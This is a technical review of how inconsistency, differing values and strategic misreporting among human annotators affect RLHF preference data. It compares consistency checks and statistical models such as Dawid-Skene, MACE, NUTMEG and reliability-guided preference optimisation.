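Annotation time is easy to record but hard to interpret. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) estimates the time per text from the gap between submissions, treating very short gaps as skipped texts and very long ones as breaks. A short gap may justify checking the judgment, but in the necklace example an annotator who values brevity could reject the 356-word list at a glance.

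### Asking the same question twice

Few datasets contain the repeated questions that would show whether annotators have settled views. *Consistency is Key* (2023) argues for measuring annotators' agreement with themselves over time, and its systematic review of natural language processing papers found that few report it.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people rejudged 75 pairs of chatbot answers after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer in 51 cases, or 68%. Someone who picks the answer they prefer 80% of the time would match themselves equally often, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. In a Bradley-Terry model, that 80% rate corresponds to a score gap of about 1.4. The scale also had a midpoint, so in some of the other 24 cases people may have stopped seeing a difference rather than switched to the other answer.

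When people first called an answer "much better", they favoured it again 74% of the time, compared with 59% for "slightly better". The researchers then kept only the "much better" pairs for their model, which left 291 of the 673 pairs where someone had expressed a preference. The samples of repeated judgments are too small to justify much confidence in that choice. The two rates differ by only about 1.4 standard errors, and 59% of 29 pairs could result from weak preferences or none at all.

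Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between, and collecting at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. They estimate that repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 project. Over 20 repeats, a random clicker should match their own earlier answers about 10 times and someone with a score gap of 3 about 18 times, so the two are easy to separate. But an honest annotator with a gap of 1 should match only about 12 times, and telling that person from a random clicker takes nearly 200 repeats. A developer who excludes people based on 20 repeats will therefore lose some whose preferences are real but mild.

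Repeating a comparison is more informative if the answers are swapped. An annotator who always clicks on the left answer will look consistent if the order stays the same, but will contradict themselves every time it is reversed. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) showed pairs again after a substantial delay and in reverse order. Ratings moved by an average of 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale, depending on the question. Combining the delay and the swap saves money, but when a rating changes, the developer can't tell whether time or position caused it.

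Not every change is noise. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* had the same people label the same texts before and after the main task, and because people learn as they work, the second label may simply be the better one. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), annotators scored 250 texts again, and their scores moved most on the texts where they had first disagreed most. Two annotators agreed with each other more closely the second time than either agreed with their own earlier scores. This doesn't necessarily mean that their original disagreement was mostly noise, because texts with very large disagreements are also the most likely to contain a stray score, which tends to move back towards the middle on any second rating.

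### Inconsistency in two RLHF datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for repeats that existing datasets contained by chance. They used PRISM, in which people rated chatbot replies, and PluriHarms, in which 100 annotators rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. Both datasets contain scores rather than comparisons, so a large change in a score would not always reverse a choice between two answers.

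To find similar items, the researchers used a language model that turns each text into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to texts with similar meanings. They paired items rated by the same person if their similarity was at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms, where annotators never rated the same prompt twice. They counted a pair as inconsistent if its scores differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of the shifts within a person's ratings.

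By this measure, 136 of 683 PRISM pairs (20%) and 240 of 673 PluriHarms pairs (36%) were inconsistent. The paper also reports that the median annotator was inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms. The 20% and 56% figures for PRISM seem to come from different pools of pairs. A robustness check in the appendix counts 43,933 PRISM pairs at the same similarity threshold and finds 55% of them inconsistent, which is much closer to the median of 56%. The paper doesn't explain how the pools relate, so it is unclear whether a fifth or about half of similar PRISM ratings conflict.

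The PluriHarms figure comes from 673 pairs of ratings on only seven pairs of prompts. The researchers judged that in four of those seven, one prompt was more harmful than the other, so an annotator who scored them 15 points apart may have been right. On the three pairs the researchers considered equivalent, 29% of the paired ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30.

### Identical replies and reworded prompts

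The stricter test in PRISM used only cases where the prompt, reply and model were all identical. That left 44 inconsistent cases with an average gap of 35 points, and Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these cases by likely cause.

| Likely cause | Cases | Example | Scores from one annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attitude | 25 (57%) | The model answers "Hello" with a greeting | 10, 50 and 100 |
| Preference constructed on the spot | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
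| Measurement artifact, such as misreading | 4 (9%) | The model merely repeats the prompt | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled view | 1 (2%) | The model agrees that no one who leads an insurrection is a good person | 63 and 85 |

These percentages describe the causes of inconsistency, not how often people lack an attitude, because the researchers left out everyone who gave similar scores twice. They also inferred the causes largely from the content. If they could think of no reason to prefer one score over another, they classified the case as a non-attitude, so unsurprisingly all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and the like were classified that way. Annotators are also most likely to drag the slider anywhere and move on when they are rating a greeting. The "Hello" scores are therefore good evidence that the ratings carry little information, but weaker evidence about why they carry so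 little.

Rewording a prompt tests whether ratings depend on its phrasing. Two PluriHarms prompts ask for ways to push a nuclear reactor past its safety limits. The first mentions overriding boron control systems and ignoring alarms, and the second mentions manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown. One annotator rated the first 100 and the second 0. About 24% of annotators gave the two prompts scores more than 30 points apart, and the average scores were 80 for the first and 65 for the second.

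Another pair asks, in two wordings, how a security researcher would reverse-engineer an app. 22% of annotators rated the two wordings more than 30 points apart, but the averages were almost equal, at 48 and 49. These differences cancelled out, so hiring more annotators would give a steadier answer for the app. For the reactor, more annotators would only confirm a 15-point difference between the wordings. A reward model trained on such ratings could learn to react to the phrasing of a dangerous request. But some of the difference may be legitimate. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and a reader might reasonably find "ignoring alarms" more sinister than a request to maximise power output.

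### How a consistency filter changes the values

Removing inconsistent annotators can shift the average view as well as reduce noise. Ghafouri and colleagues split the PluriHarms annotators at the median level of inconsistency, and the more consistent half rated prompts as more harmful by 13.2 points on average. Across annotators, inconsistency and average harm rating had a correlation of -0.65. A developer who keeps only the consistent half therefore gets a stricter standard of harm, and perhaps a model that refuses more requests. The paper's introduction describes the 13.2 points as the effect of filtering, but it is the gap between the halves. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points.

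This result does not use the repeated or reworded prompts. The researchers had three language models sort the prompts into 36 themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and kept only the labels on which all three agreed. For each annotator and each theme with at least five rated prompts, they calculated

$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme}}{\text{variance expected in random sets of that annotator's ratings}}$$

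A ratio near 1 means that the annotator's ratings vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. The researchers read this as a sign of weak or absent preferences, but careful distinctions between prompts on the same theme could also produce it. Suppose two annotators rate five prompts on privacy. The first gives 80, 80, 85, 85 and 90. The second, who considers some of the requests harmless, gives 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. If the expected variance is 1,000 for both, their ratios are 0.014 and 0.8. The second annotator is more permissive on average (60 against 84) and looks far less consistent, but both might give the same scores if asked again.

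Random clicking could also produce part of the pattern, because random scores average about 50 and would pull down the ratings of harmful prompts. But someone whose honest average is 80 would need to click at random on more than four in ten prompts to lower that average by 13 points, and random clicks would also raise their scores for harmless prompts. Without true repeats, the data can't show how much of the gap comes from noise and how much from a sincerely more permissive view, and a filter would remove both.

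The paper also reports that filtering changes the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The researchers simulated this by repeatedly drawing five annotators for each prompt and recording whether most of them rated its harm above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, the verdict changed on 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half, and on 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. The paper does not show how it gets from these counts to 18.6%. If the figure adds the two together, keeping only the more consistent half changed about 11% of verdicts. Dropping a random half of the annotators would also change some verdicts, but the paper doesn't report how many. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether filtering or weighting by consistency makes a better reward model.

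PluriHarms also looked for a way to screen out inconsistent annotators in advance and found none. Race, gender, age, education, income, politics, religion and several psychological measures explained almost none of the variation in consistency among 97 annotators. This is a reason not to blame the noise on any particular group. Filtering out inconsistent annotators may still favor some views over others, since people within the same demographic group can disagree about harm.

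### Inattention and richer noise models

Ghafouri and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that all this is ordinary carelessness, which clearer tasks and better screening would mostly remove. They say the inconsistency persists among annotators who pass attention checks and answer unambiguous items consistently, and that it varies with wording and content. They give no figures for the first claim. The second is more persuasive for the reactor prompts, where scores shifted mostly in one direction, than for the greetings, where boredom would explain the scores just as well.

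Another objection is that the findings are correct but better statistics can account for them, for example by giving each annotator their own parameters in a Bradley-Terry model. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such models are available. They reply that a developer should discard a non-attitude, rewrite a confusing instruction and keep a genuine preference, and that a single noise term can't distinguish these cases. They also argue that standard noise models are poorly suited to errors that lean towards permissiveness. This second argument seems weaker, because a model could include a separate leaning for each annotator. The developer would still need other evidence to decide whether that leaning was an error to correct or a value to respect.

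### Who passes a consistency check

Swapping the answers or rewording the prompt does not overcome the limits of simple repetition. An annotator who sincerely prefers brevity, one who takes "helpful" to mean "quick to read", and one who misreports to push for brevity can each pass all of these checks.

A developer can look for annotators who interpret "helpful" differently from others. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend replacing broad criteria with specific ones, such as whether an answer is accurate, complete and clearly written, and interviewing 10 to 20 annotators about how they understand the terms. With enough data, a developer can also test whether people from different groups who otherwise judge alike diverge on a particular item, which would suggest that they understand it differently. These methods would not expose annotators who misreport strategically, because they can also lie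 in interviews.

### Questions with known answers

Known-answer questions are a sound test of attention only when no reasonable value could support the wrong choice. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* included pairs in which both responses were identical. In a preference task that offers "about the same", an annotator who rates one of two identical responses much better is almost certainly not reading them.

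The method fails on contested questions. Balayn and Bozzon (2019), in *Designing Evaluations of Machine Learning Models for Subjective Inference*, examined toxicity ratings of 100,000 Wikipedia comments by about 3,500 crowd workers. The project had already screened the workers with ten known-answer questions and consistency tests, but mistakes remained. Balayn and Bozzon distinguished spammers, workers who make occasional mistakes, and workers who interpret comments differently from the majority. A quality score based on patterns of disagreement identified the spammers but could not separate occasional mistakes from valid minority judgments. The uncertain cases made up only 2.3% of workers, and removing them barely changed the overall level of disagreement. But 2.3% is about 80 people, which would be enough to include everyone in a small minority.

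Suppose a developer uses the prompt about physically disciplining a pet as a known-answer question and marks "never acceptable" as correct. An annotator who sincerely disagrees will fail, however carefully they read the prompt. The check then measures agreement with the developer, so it is appropriate only for annotators whose role is to apply company policy.

Ghafouri and colleagues faced the same difficulty with the four pairs of prompts that they considered unequally harmful. They expected annotators to find a question about self-injury less harmful when the user says they want to avoid the risks, but about 11% of annotators rated that version more harmful by over 15 points. The researchers interpret such reversals as probable non-attitudes but concede that unusual values could explain them. An annotator who believes that people often disguise harmful requests with a reassuring purpose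 would have a coherent reason to rate that version more harmful.

### Asking annotators for their reasons

When annotators explain their labels, each label can be judged by the annotator's own standard instead of the developer's. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried this in *VariErr NLI* with 500 English inference questions, which ask whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Four annotators gave 1,933 labels, each with a one-sentence reason, and answered "I don't know" another 331 times. At least a month later, the same annotators saw all the reasons, including their own, without names and judged whether each made sense. A label counted as an error only if none of the annotators who had given it still accepted their own reason.

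In one item, the first statement is that a newspaper insert might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the second is that it can cost as much as $5. One annotator labeled this a contradiction but later rejected their own reason, because a low minimum price doesn't rule out a high maximum. Two of the other annotators still accepted the reason, so whether the label counts as an error depends on who judges it.

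In Weber-Genzel and colleagues' study, annotators stood by 89% of their reasons. Of the 878 different labels that the items had received, 129 turned out to be errors, affecting 188 of the 500 items. Unlike a majority vote, this method keeps a label that only one person chose if that person still defends it. But annotators in the minority may give in to the others, because they read everyone's reasons before judging their own. The study also tested the method only on English inference questions, which give annotators more to reason about than matters of taste do.

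They also tested whether software could find the errors without a second round. Of the 100 labels that GPT-4, then a leading model, ranked as most suspicious, 46 were errors and at least 43 were valid labels on questions with more than one valid answer. Deleting all 100 would have removed almost as many valid labels as errors.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the same data using two definitions of error. When an error meant departing from the consensus, ambiguous questions had about nine times the odds of error. Part of that increase is built in, because the researchers identified ambiguity from the annotations themselves. When an error meant that the annotator later rejected their own reason, ambiguous questions had about a third lower odds of error. The data came from only four annotators, so the exact numbers may not carry over to other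 projects. But the results suggest that when a question is open to interpretation, annotators who depart from the consensus still mean what they wrote, so a filter based on consensus would delete labels that the annotators would defend.

The reasons annotators give can also mislead. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), researchers secretly swapped the recorded choices of 50 annotators, four times each, and 39 never objected. Some justified the answer they had not chosen. Others gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so a developer who compares reasons with labels might catch some wrong clicks.

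The annotators in that experiment were not trying to deceive anyone, whereas a strategic annotator can prepare reasons in advance. Someone who wants to make the system briefer can write "too long" beside every answer they reject, just as an annotator who sincerely prefers short answers would.

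## Modelling reliability and values for each annotator

When several people have judged the same pairs, a developer can estimate how reliable each of them is without knowing any right answers. The estimates are based on who agrees with whom, so they depend on the model's assumptions about disagreement. If the model allows only one true label per pair, it counts every other answer as an error. It can instead allow each group of annotators its own true label, so that some of those answers count as a shared view, but then the developer has to know who belongs to which group.

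### An error table for each annotator

Most of these models derive from work on a medical problem, in which observers recording the same facts about a patient sometimes contradict each other. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates without knowing which of them is right.

Their model describes how the labels came about. Each item $i$ has a true label $t$, which occurs with probability $\pi_t$. Annotator $j$ then reports label $k$ with probability $C^{(j)}_{tk}$, which comes from that annotator's own error table. Given the true label, annotators make their mistakes independently. With two labels, an error table might look like this:

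| True label | Reports A | Reports B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% |
| B | 30% | 70% |

The developer knows neither the true labels nor the tables, so the algorithm estimates them in turns. It starts from a rough guess, such as the share of votes for each label. Using the current tables, it calculates how probable each true label is for each item, given the labels $y_{ij}$ that the item received:

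$$\gamma_{it} = \frac{\pi_t \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_{ij}}}{\sum_{t'} \pi_{t'} \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t',\,y_{ij}}}$$

It then recalculates each annotator's table. The entry for reporting B when the truth is A becomes the share of the annotator's labels that are B, with each item weighted by the probability that its true label is A. The steps alternate until the estimates converge, though not necessarily to the best solution.

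Suppose two annotators who are each right 70% of the time choose A, and a third who is right 95% of the time chooses B. If both labels are equally common, the weight for A is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.0245 and the weight for B is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.0855, so B has a 78% chance of being the true label. One annotator can therefore outvote two others, but only after agreeing with people on other items often enough to be rated more reliable.

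Agreement rates are enough to work out the accuracies when each annotator is equally accurate on both labels. If annotators 1 and 2 have accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ and agree on a share $a_{12}$ of items, then

$$2a_{12} - 1 = (2p_1 - 1)(2p_2 - 1)$$

Three annotators give three such equations. If the pairs agree on 74%, 58% and 56% of items, the accuracies are 90%, 80% and 60%. However, accuracies of 10%, 20% and 40% would produce the same agreement, so the developer has to assume that annotators are mostly right. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes the same ambiguity in models of comparisons. The calculation also assumes that annotators make mistakes independently. Two annotators who share a minority view break this assumption because they depart from the majority on the same items.

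Error tables are less informative for preference data than for medical diagnosis. A table can show that a doctor reports a disease too often, because "present" and "absent" mean the same thing for every patient. In a comparison, A and B are only positions on a screen. If the answers appear in random order, an annotator who always prefers the shorter one has the same error rate in both rows, and the table shows only how often they depart from the estimated truth. A developer could reveal this preference by recoding the labels as "chose the shorter answer" and "chose the longer answer", but would first have to suspect that length matters.

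### A chance of spamming

MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation) replaces the error table with a simpler model of bad labels. Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (*Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, 2013) designed it for paid online workers, some of whom click quickly to earn more. With probability $\theta_j$, annotator $j$ tries to label an item correctly and always succeeds. Otherwise, the annotator spams, drawing a label from a personal distribution $\xi_j$ that is the same for every item and does not depend on the true label. This distribution can represent always clicking the first option or clicking at random.

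The algorithm estimates the true labels together with every annotator's $\theta_j$ and $\xi_j$. On tasks with expert answers, $\theta_j$ correlated with the annotators' actual accuracy at about 0.9. Hovy and colleagues obtained those correlations with a prior that favours values near 0 and 1, reasoning that people either try or don't care. That may describe workers on factual tasks, but a thoughtful annotator with unusual taste would fall in the middle.

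Suppose an annotator labels 100 pairs and disagrees with the majority on 30 of them. If the model takes the majority's labels as the truth and assumes that spammers choose evenly between two labels, a random label is wrong half the time. The expected share of disagreements is then $(1-\theta)/2$, and setting this to 0.30 gives $\theta = 0.4$. Under this model, the annotator clicked at random on 60 pairs and matched the majority on 30 of them by chance.

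Now suppose the annotator belongs to a group that sincerely disagrees with the majority on 28 of those 30 pairs and agrees with it on the other 72. The annotator differs from the group on only two of the 100 pairs, so setting $(1-\theta)/2$ to 0.02 gives $\theta = 0.96$.

The same 100 labels thus support a reliability of 0.4 or 0.96, depending on whose judgment is treated as the truth. This choice also changes the weight each label gets. At a reliability of 0.4, the annotator is right 70% of the time, so a label favouring A multiplies the odds of A by 2.3. At 0.96, the annotator is right 98% of the time, and the same label multiplies the odds by 49.

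### A true label for each group

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) extends MACE by giving each item a separate true label $T_{ik}$ for each group $k$. An annotator who tries gives their own group's true label, and one who spams draws from $\xi_j$, as in MACE. The algorithm estimates every group's labels and each annotator's reliability, but the developer has to specify which group each annotator belongs to.

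Agreement within the group distinguishes a shared view from spam. Suppose three members label a pair on which the majority favours A, and all three choose B. If they were spammers with a reliability of 0.4, each would choose B 30% of the time, and all three would do so 2.7% of the time. If the group has its own view and its members have a reliability of 0.96, the chance is 47%, because the model initially treats A and B as equally likely to be the group's preference. One such pair multiplies the odds of a shared view over spam by about 17, and a few more are enough to decide between the two explanations.

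This evidence disappears if only one member of a group labels each pair. The group's true label could be either one, so the model assigns each label a 50% probability whatever the annotator's reliability, and any label they choose can be read as their group's sincere view. Putting a lone dissenter in a group of one would therefore protect them from a low score, but would equally protect someone who clicks at random.

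Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on simulated data in which they knew every annotator's true view. They created 150 annotators, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority group, and 500 items with two possible labels. Each item received five labels, so each annotator labelled about 17 items on average. They varied the share of items on which the groups disagreed from none to all, and the average rate of spamming from zero to 25%. They compared NUTMEG with a majority vote, Dawid-Skene, MACE and two other models that assume a single truth.

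As the groups disagreed more often, all five other methods became worse at recovering the minority's views, while NUTMEG stayed accurate for both groups. Its reliability estimates had an average correlation of 0.81 with the annotators' true reliability, compared with 0.58 for MACE. Results for the minority fell by an average of 4.22% as the spamming rate rose from zero to 25%. NUTMEG overestimated how often the groups disagreed when they almost never did, and underestimated it when they almost always did.

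These results come from favourable conditions, because the simulated annotators behaved just as NUTMEG assumes. They belonged to known groups, everyone in a group held the same view, and spammers clicked at random. The gap between 0.81 and 0.58 shows how much a single-truth model loses when those assumptions hold, but not how NUTMEG performs when members of a group disagree with each other.

Ivey and colleagues also varied the size of the minority, with 10% spam and disagreement on 20% of items. When the minority made up 30% of annotators, five labels per item were enough to recover its views with 92% accuracy. When it made up 10%, even 15 labels per item were too few. A baseline that gives the minority the majority's label on every item would be about 80% accurate in this setting.

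Much of the difficulty comes from items that no one in a smaller group has labelled. With five randomly chosen annotators per item, a group that makes up 10% of annotators has no one judging about 59% of the items, and a group that makes up 30% has no one judging about 17%. When no member of a group has labelled an item, NUTMEG can use the group's average answer on other items where the remaining groups gave the same labels as on this one. A minority that usually agrees with the majority will then appear to agree on this item too. A developer who wants to know a small group's view should therefore assign its members to the disputed pairs instead of buying more labels from everyone.

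Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on real data from POPQUORN, which contains ratings of politeness and offensiveness along with annotators' age, gender, race and education. They dropped groups that supplied 5% or less of the annotations, trained classifiers on the cleaned labels, and checked how well the classifiers predicted ratings by different annotators in each group. For politeness, classifiers trained on NUTMEG's labels did better than those trained on the raw labels, majority votes or MACE's labels. For offensiveness, none of the methods differed significantly. The researchers suggest that disagreements about offensiveness, such as whether vulgar language makes an encouraging remark offensive, did not correspond to these demographic groups.

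### Shared scores, personal deviations and noise

Bradley-Terry models can make the same distinction. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, which its authors published in 2025, describes two ways to add carelessness to comparisons. An annotator can switch between attentive and random answers, as in MACE, or every choice can become somewhat more random, which has the same effect as shrinking the score gap. Adding a personal deviation to the shrunken gap gives

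$$P_i(A \text{ over } B) = \sigma\Big(\beta_i\big[(r_A - r_B) + (d_{i,A} - d_{i,B})\big]\Big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $r_A$ is answer A's score for annotators in general. The deviation $d_{i,A}$ is how much more or less annotator $i$, or their group, values that answer. The consistency $\beta_i$ is lower for noisier annotators. At 0, the annotator is equally likely to choose either answer, and at larger values their choices follow the scores more closely.

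Without further restrictions, different parameter values can give the same probabilities. Doubling every score and deviation and halving every $\beta_i$ changes none of the probabilities, so the developer has to fix the scale, for example by setting the average $\beta_i$ to 1. The deviations also have to average zero across annotators, because otherwise subtracting any amount from the shared scores and adding it to everyone's deviations would leave the probabilities unchanged.

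Even then, noise and values cannot be separated if every annotator can have a different deviation for every answer. Suppose the shared gap is 2 and an annotator chooses the usual favourite 73% of the time, which implies a personal gap of 1. The annotator could have a consistency of 0.5 and no deviation, or a consistency of 1 and a deviation of -1. More labels on the same pair only make the 73% estimate more precise, and each new answer adds another unknown deviation.

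The two can be separated when the deviation follows a pattern across answers. Suppose the model allows annotators' values to differ only in how much they care about length. One annotator is noisy, with a consistency of 0.5. Another has a consistency of 1 but subtracts 1 from an answer's score for each unit of extra length. The table shows how often each chooses the usual favourite when the shared gap is 2.

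| The usual favourite is | Noisy annotator | Annotator who values brevity |
|---|---|---|
| One unit longer | 73% | 73% |
| Equally long | 73% | 88% |
| One unit shorter | 73% | 95% |

A developer can't distinguish the two using only pairs in the top row, but can by comparing the top and bottom rows, with about 70 labels of each kind needed to reach three standard errors. The developer also has to include the right feature in the model. If the second annotator cared about politeness and the model contained only length, most of the deviation would look like noise. Repeated questions provide a separate check, because a stable deviation leaves an annotator's answers consistent.

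### When the model has no room for values

Models that leave out the deviation can misclassify annotators with different values as adversaries. In the model from *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), all workers share the same scores and differ only in consistency, which ranges from -1 to 1. The researchers interpret 0 as a random spammer and -1 as an adversary who reports the opposite of the truth. A negative value reverses a worker's labels, so they count as evidence for the other answer.

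This makes sense for the researchers' main dataset, in which people judged which of two faces was older and the actual ages are known. On 250,249 comparisons, the method ordered 79.21% of pairs correctly, against 79.01% for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. The gain may have been so small because the original project had already removed workers who failed easy questions. The advantage grew when Shejole and colleagues added artificial spammers, up to 44% of all workers, including some who reversed their answers.

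The same reversal would be harmful if people disagreed about values. Suppose 60 annotators prefer short answers by a gap of 1 and 40 prefer long answers by the same gap. An ordinary pooled model estimates a gap of 0.19 in favour of short answers. The signed model can fit the data perfectly by giving the 60 a consistency of 1, the 40 a consistency of -1 and short answers a gap of 1. It then counts votes for long answers as evidence for short ones, and the trained system would favour short answers as if everyone had preferred them.

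One safeguard is to limit the annotator parameters. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) fits a Bradley-Terry model to clinicians' ratings of answers to questions about mental healthcare. Each clinician has a multiplier between 0.5 and 2 and an offset between -3 and 3. These limits stop the model from resolving contradictions by giving one clinician extreme parameter values. Because the multiplier is always positive, the model also can't ignore or reverse a clinician's ratings.

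### What shrinkage does to people with few labels

Most annotators provide too few labels for a precise estimate of their values. Models therefore use shrinkage, which combines each annotator's own estimate with the population average.

$$\text{estimate} = \omega \times \text{own estimate} + (1-\omega) \times \text{average}, \qquad \omega = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V}$$

$\tau^2$ is the true variance between people, and $V$ is the sampling variance of the annotator's own estimate. More labels reduce $V$ and bring $\omega$ closer to 1. Suppose $\tau^2$ is 1 and $V$ is 4 divided by the number of labels. An annotator whose own estimate is a deviation of 2 towards brevity gets a weighted estimate of 1.0 after four labels and 1.8 after 36.

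Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, tested shrinkage on 1,394 people from PRISM, who had scored chatbot replies from 0 to 100. The method adjusts a shared reward model to each person by estimating how generous they are overall and how strongly their scores respond to the model's. The typical prediction error was 25.5 points with the same adjustment for everyone, 23.7 with a separate adjustment fitted to each person alone, and 23.3 with shrinkage. Shrinkage did worse than the common adjustment with about three ratings per person, but better with five or more. Separate adjustments needed 20 ratings per person to match the common adjustment.

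Predictions improved for 71.9% of annotators but worsened for the other 28.1%, which these averages don't show. Raj warns that if underrepresented groups provide fewer ratings, shrinkage will pull their estimates more strongly towards the average, and recommends auditing minority annotators when extreme views matter. A model with groups can pull estimates towards each group's average instead, but this helps only if the grouping captures what annotators disagree about. Of six demographic characteristics, only gender had a detectable effect on how generous people's ratings were, and it explained less than 2% of the variation.

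The improvement is also little evidence about values, because most of it came from learning how generous each person was. In a comparison, generosity cancels out because it adds the same amount to both answers. The strength of a person's response to the shared scores remains, but it changes how decisive they seem, not which answer the model expects them to prefer. Raj accordingly found that the model ordered 68.34% of pairs correctly both with and without shrinkage. A model needs deviations for each annotator that are tied to the content to predict that one will prefer the short answer and another the long one.

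### Modelling the spread of opinion

A developer who doesn't know who made each label can still estimate how much opinions vary. Distributional reward models do this by giving each answer a range of scores. In the version that Zhang and colleagues built, answer A's score has a normal distribution with mean $\mu_A$ and standard deviation $\sigma_A$. The score difference between two answers then also has a normal distribution, with mean $\mu_A - \mu_B$ and variance

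$$\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B$$

The correlation $\rho$ accounts for annotators' tendency to score similar answers alike. The researchers set it higher for pairs that more annotators called a tie. A score difference below 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. Training adjusts the means and standard deviations until the predicted shares of these labels match those in the annotators' actual labels.

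For example, suppose two pairs each have a mean difference of 0.5 in favour of A. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the model predicts that 2% of annotators will significantly prefer A and almost nobody will significantly prefer B. If the standard deviation is 2, the predictions are 31% for A and 16% for B. An ordinary reward model could give both pairs the same score gap.

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the model's better detection of disputed pairs did not reduce its accuracy. On MultiPref, it predicted individual preferences correctly 66.4% of the time, compared with 66.3% for a Bradley-Terry model trained on majority votes. A different design, which predicted the full distribution of one-to-five ratings, detected disagreement best on HelpSteer2 but was about two points less accurate than the Bradley-Terry model.

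A developer can use such a model to predict that an answer will be divisive before anyone has collected several judgments of it. But like other estimates from pooled labels, the prediction can't show whether values, carelessness or manipulation caused the division.

### Reliability-guided training

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) brings Dawid-Skene directly into the training of language models with a method called Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO). RGPO assumes that each comparison has one unknown true preference, which is the first answer, the second answer or a tie. It gives each annotator a three-by-three error table and measures their reliability as the average of the three entries for correct labels.

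RGPO trains on the most probable true preference for each pair and leaves out probable ties. It also gives pairs more weight when reliable annotators agree on them. If $H$ is the entropy of the reliability-weighted votes, which is 0 when they are unanimous and 1 when they are evenly split, a pair's weight is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tanh\frac{1-H}{\lambda} + 1\right)$$

With $\lambda = 1$, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88. If four equally reliable annotators split three to one, the weight is 0.59, and if they split evenly, it is 0.5. Contested pairs that stay in the training data therefore have considerable influence. Other training methods discount doubtful labels without using annotator identities.

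Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (8 billion) on MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They tested the models on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks that compare a model's answers with those of an older GPT-4 model. With direct preference optimization on MultiPref, RGPO raised Llama 3's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 35.6% to 38.3% and its Arena-Hard win rate from 43.7% to 46.6%. About 70% of the AlpacaEval gain remained when the researchers left out the weights, but less than a tenth remained when they left out the estimated labels. The largest gain on MultiPref came from combining RGPO with another training method on Qwen2.5, which raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 69.1% to 85.4% before adjusting for length. Results fell slightly in a few combinations.

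Many disputed pairs were lost, as the share counted as ties rose from 12% to 29% on MultiPref and from 12% to 32% on HelpSteer2. Huang and colleagues describe this as removing ambiguous and noisy samples, but a pair on which two groups have clear and opposite preferences could also be counted as a tie. They say that the single true preference is a statistical summary and need not be objectively correct. In the error tables, however, a sincere departure from it still counts as unreliability, as in the example with 30 departures.

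The benchmarks could not have revealed a loss of minority views. Zhang and colleagues tested the Arena-Hard judging prompt, which asks an AI model to compare two answers, on the MultiPref dataset. The model picked a winner in 74% of the pairs on which annotators disagreed and 73% of the pairs on which they agreed. A system can therefore score well by consistently giving the answer this judge favours.

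The reliability scores also need careful interpretation. On MultiPref they averaged 0.65, and the researchers traced scores below 0.4 mainly to annotators with very few labels. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues treated the first label listed for each pair as one annotator's, the second as another's, and so on, which reduced about 1,000 people to six nominal annotators. RGPO still improved most results on that dataset, but the six scores don't indicate whether any actual person was careless, dissenting or dishonest.

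### Blocs, lone dissenters and false groups

All these models measure how well an annotator's labels fit a pattern, so an organised manipulator can score better than an honest individual. Suppose 15 accounts agree to misreport on the same 28 of 100 pairs, and each also makes two unrelated departures. If the developer treats them as a group, the group's estimated truth will match the false labels and each account will have a reliability of 0.96. A sincere annotator who belongs to no recorded group and also departs from the majority on 30 pairs gets 0.4.

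Shared conditions can create a similar pattern without any agreement between annotators. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that annotators often work for the same vendor, in the same region and under similar conditions. If fatigue makes 30% of them 10 percentage points more likely to choose the short answer, that answer's overall share rises by 3 points. Hiring more annotators under the same conditions won't remove the shift. Nobody has directly measured how strongly such conditions correlate RLHF annotators' labels, so a developer who finds a cluster can't assume it reflects either values or collusion.

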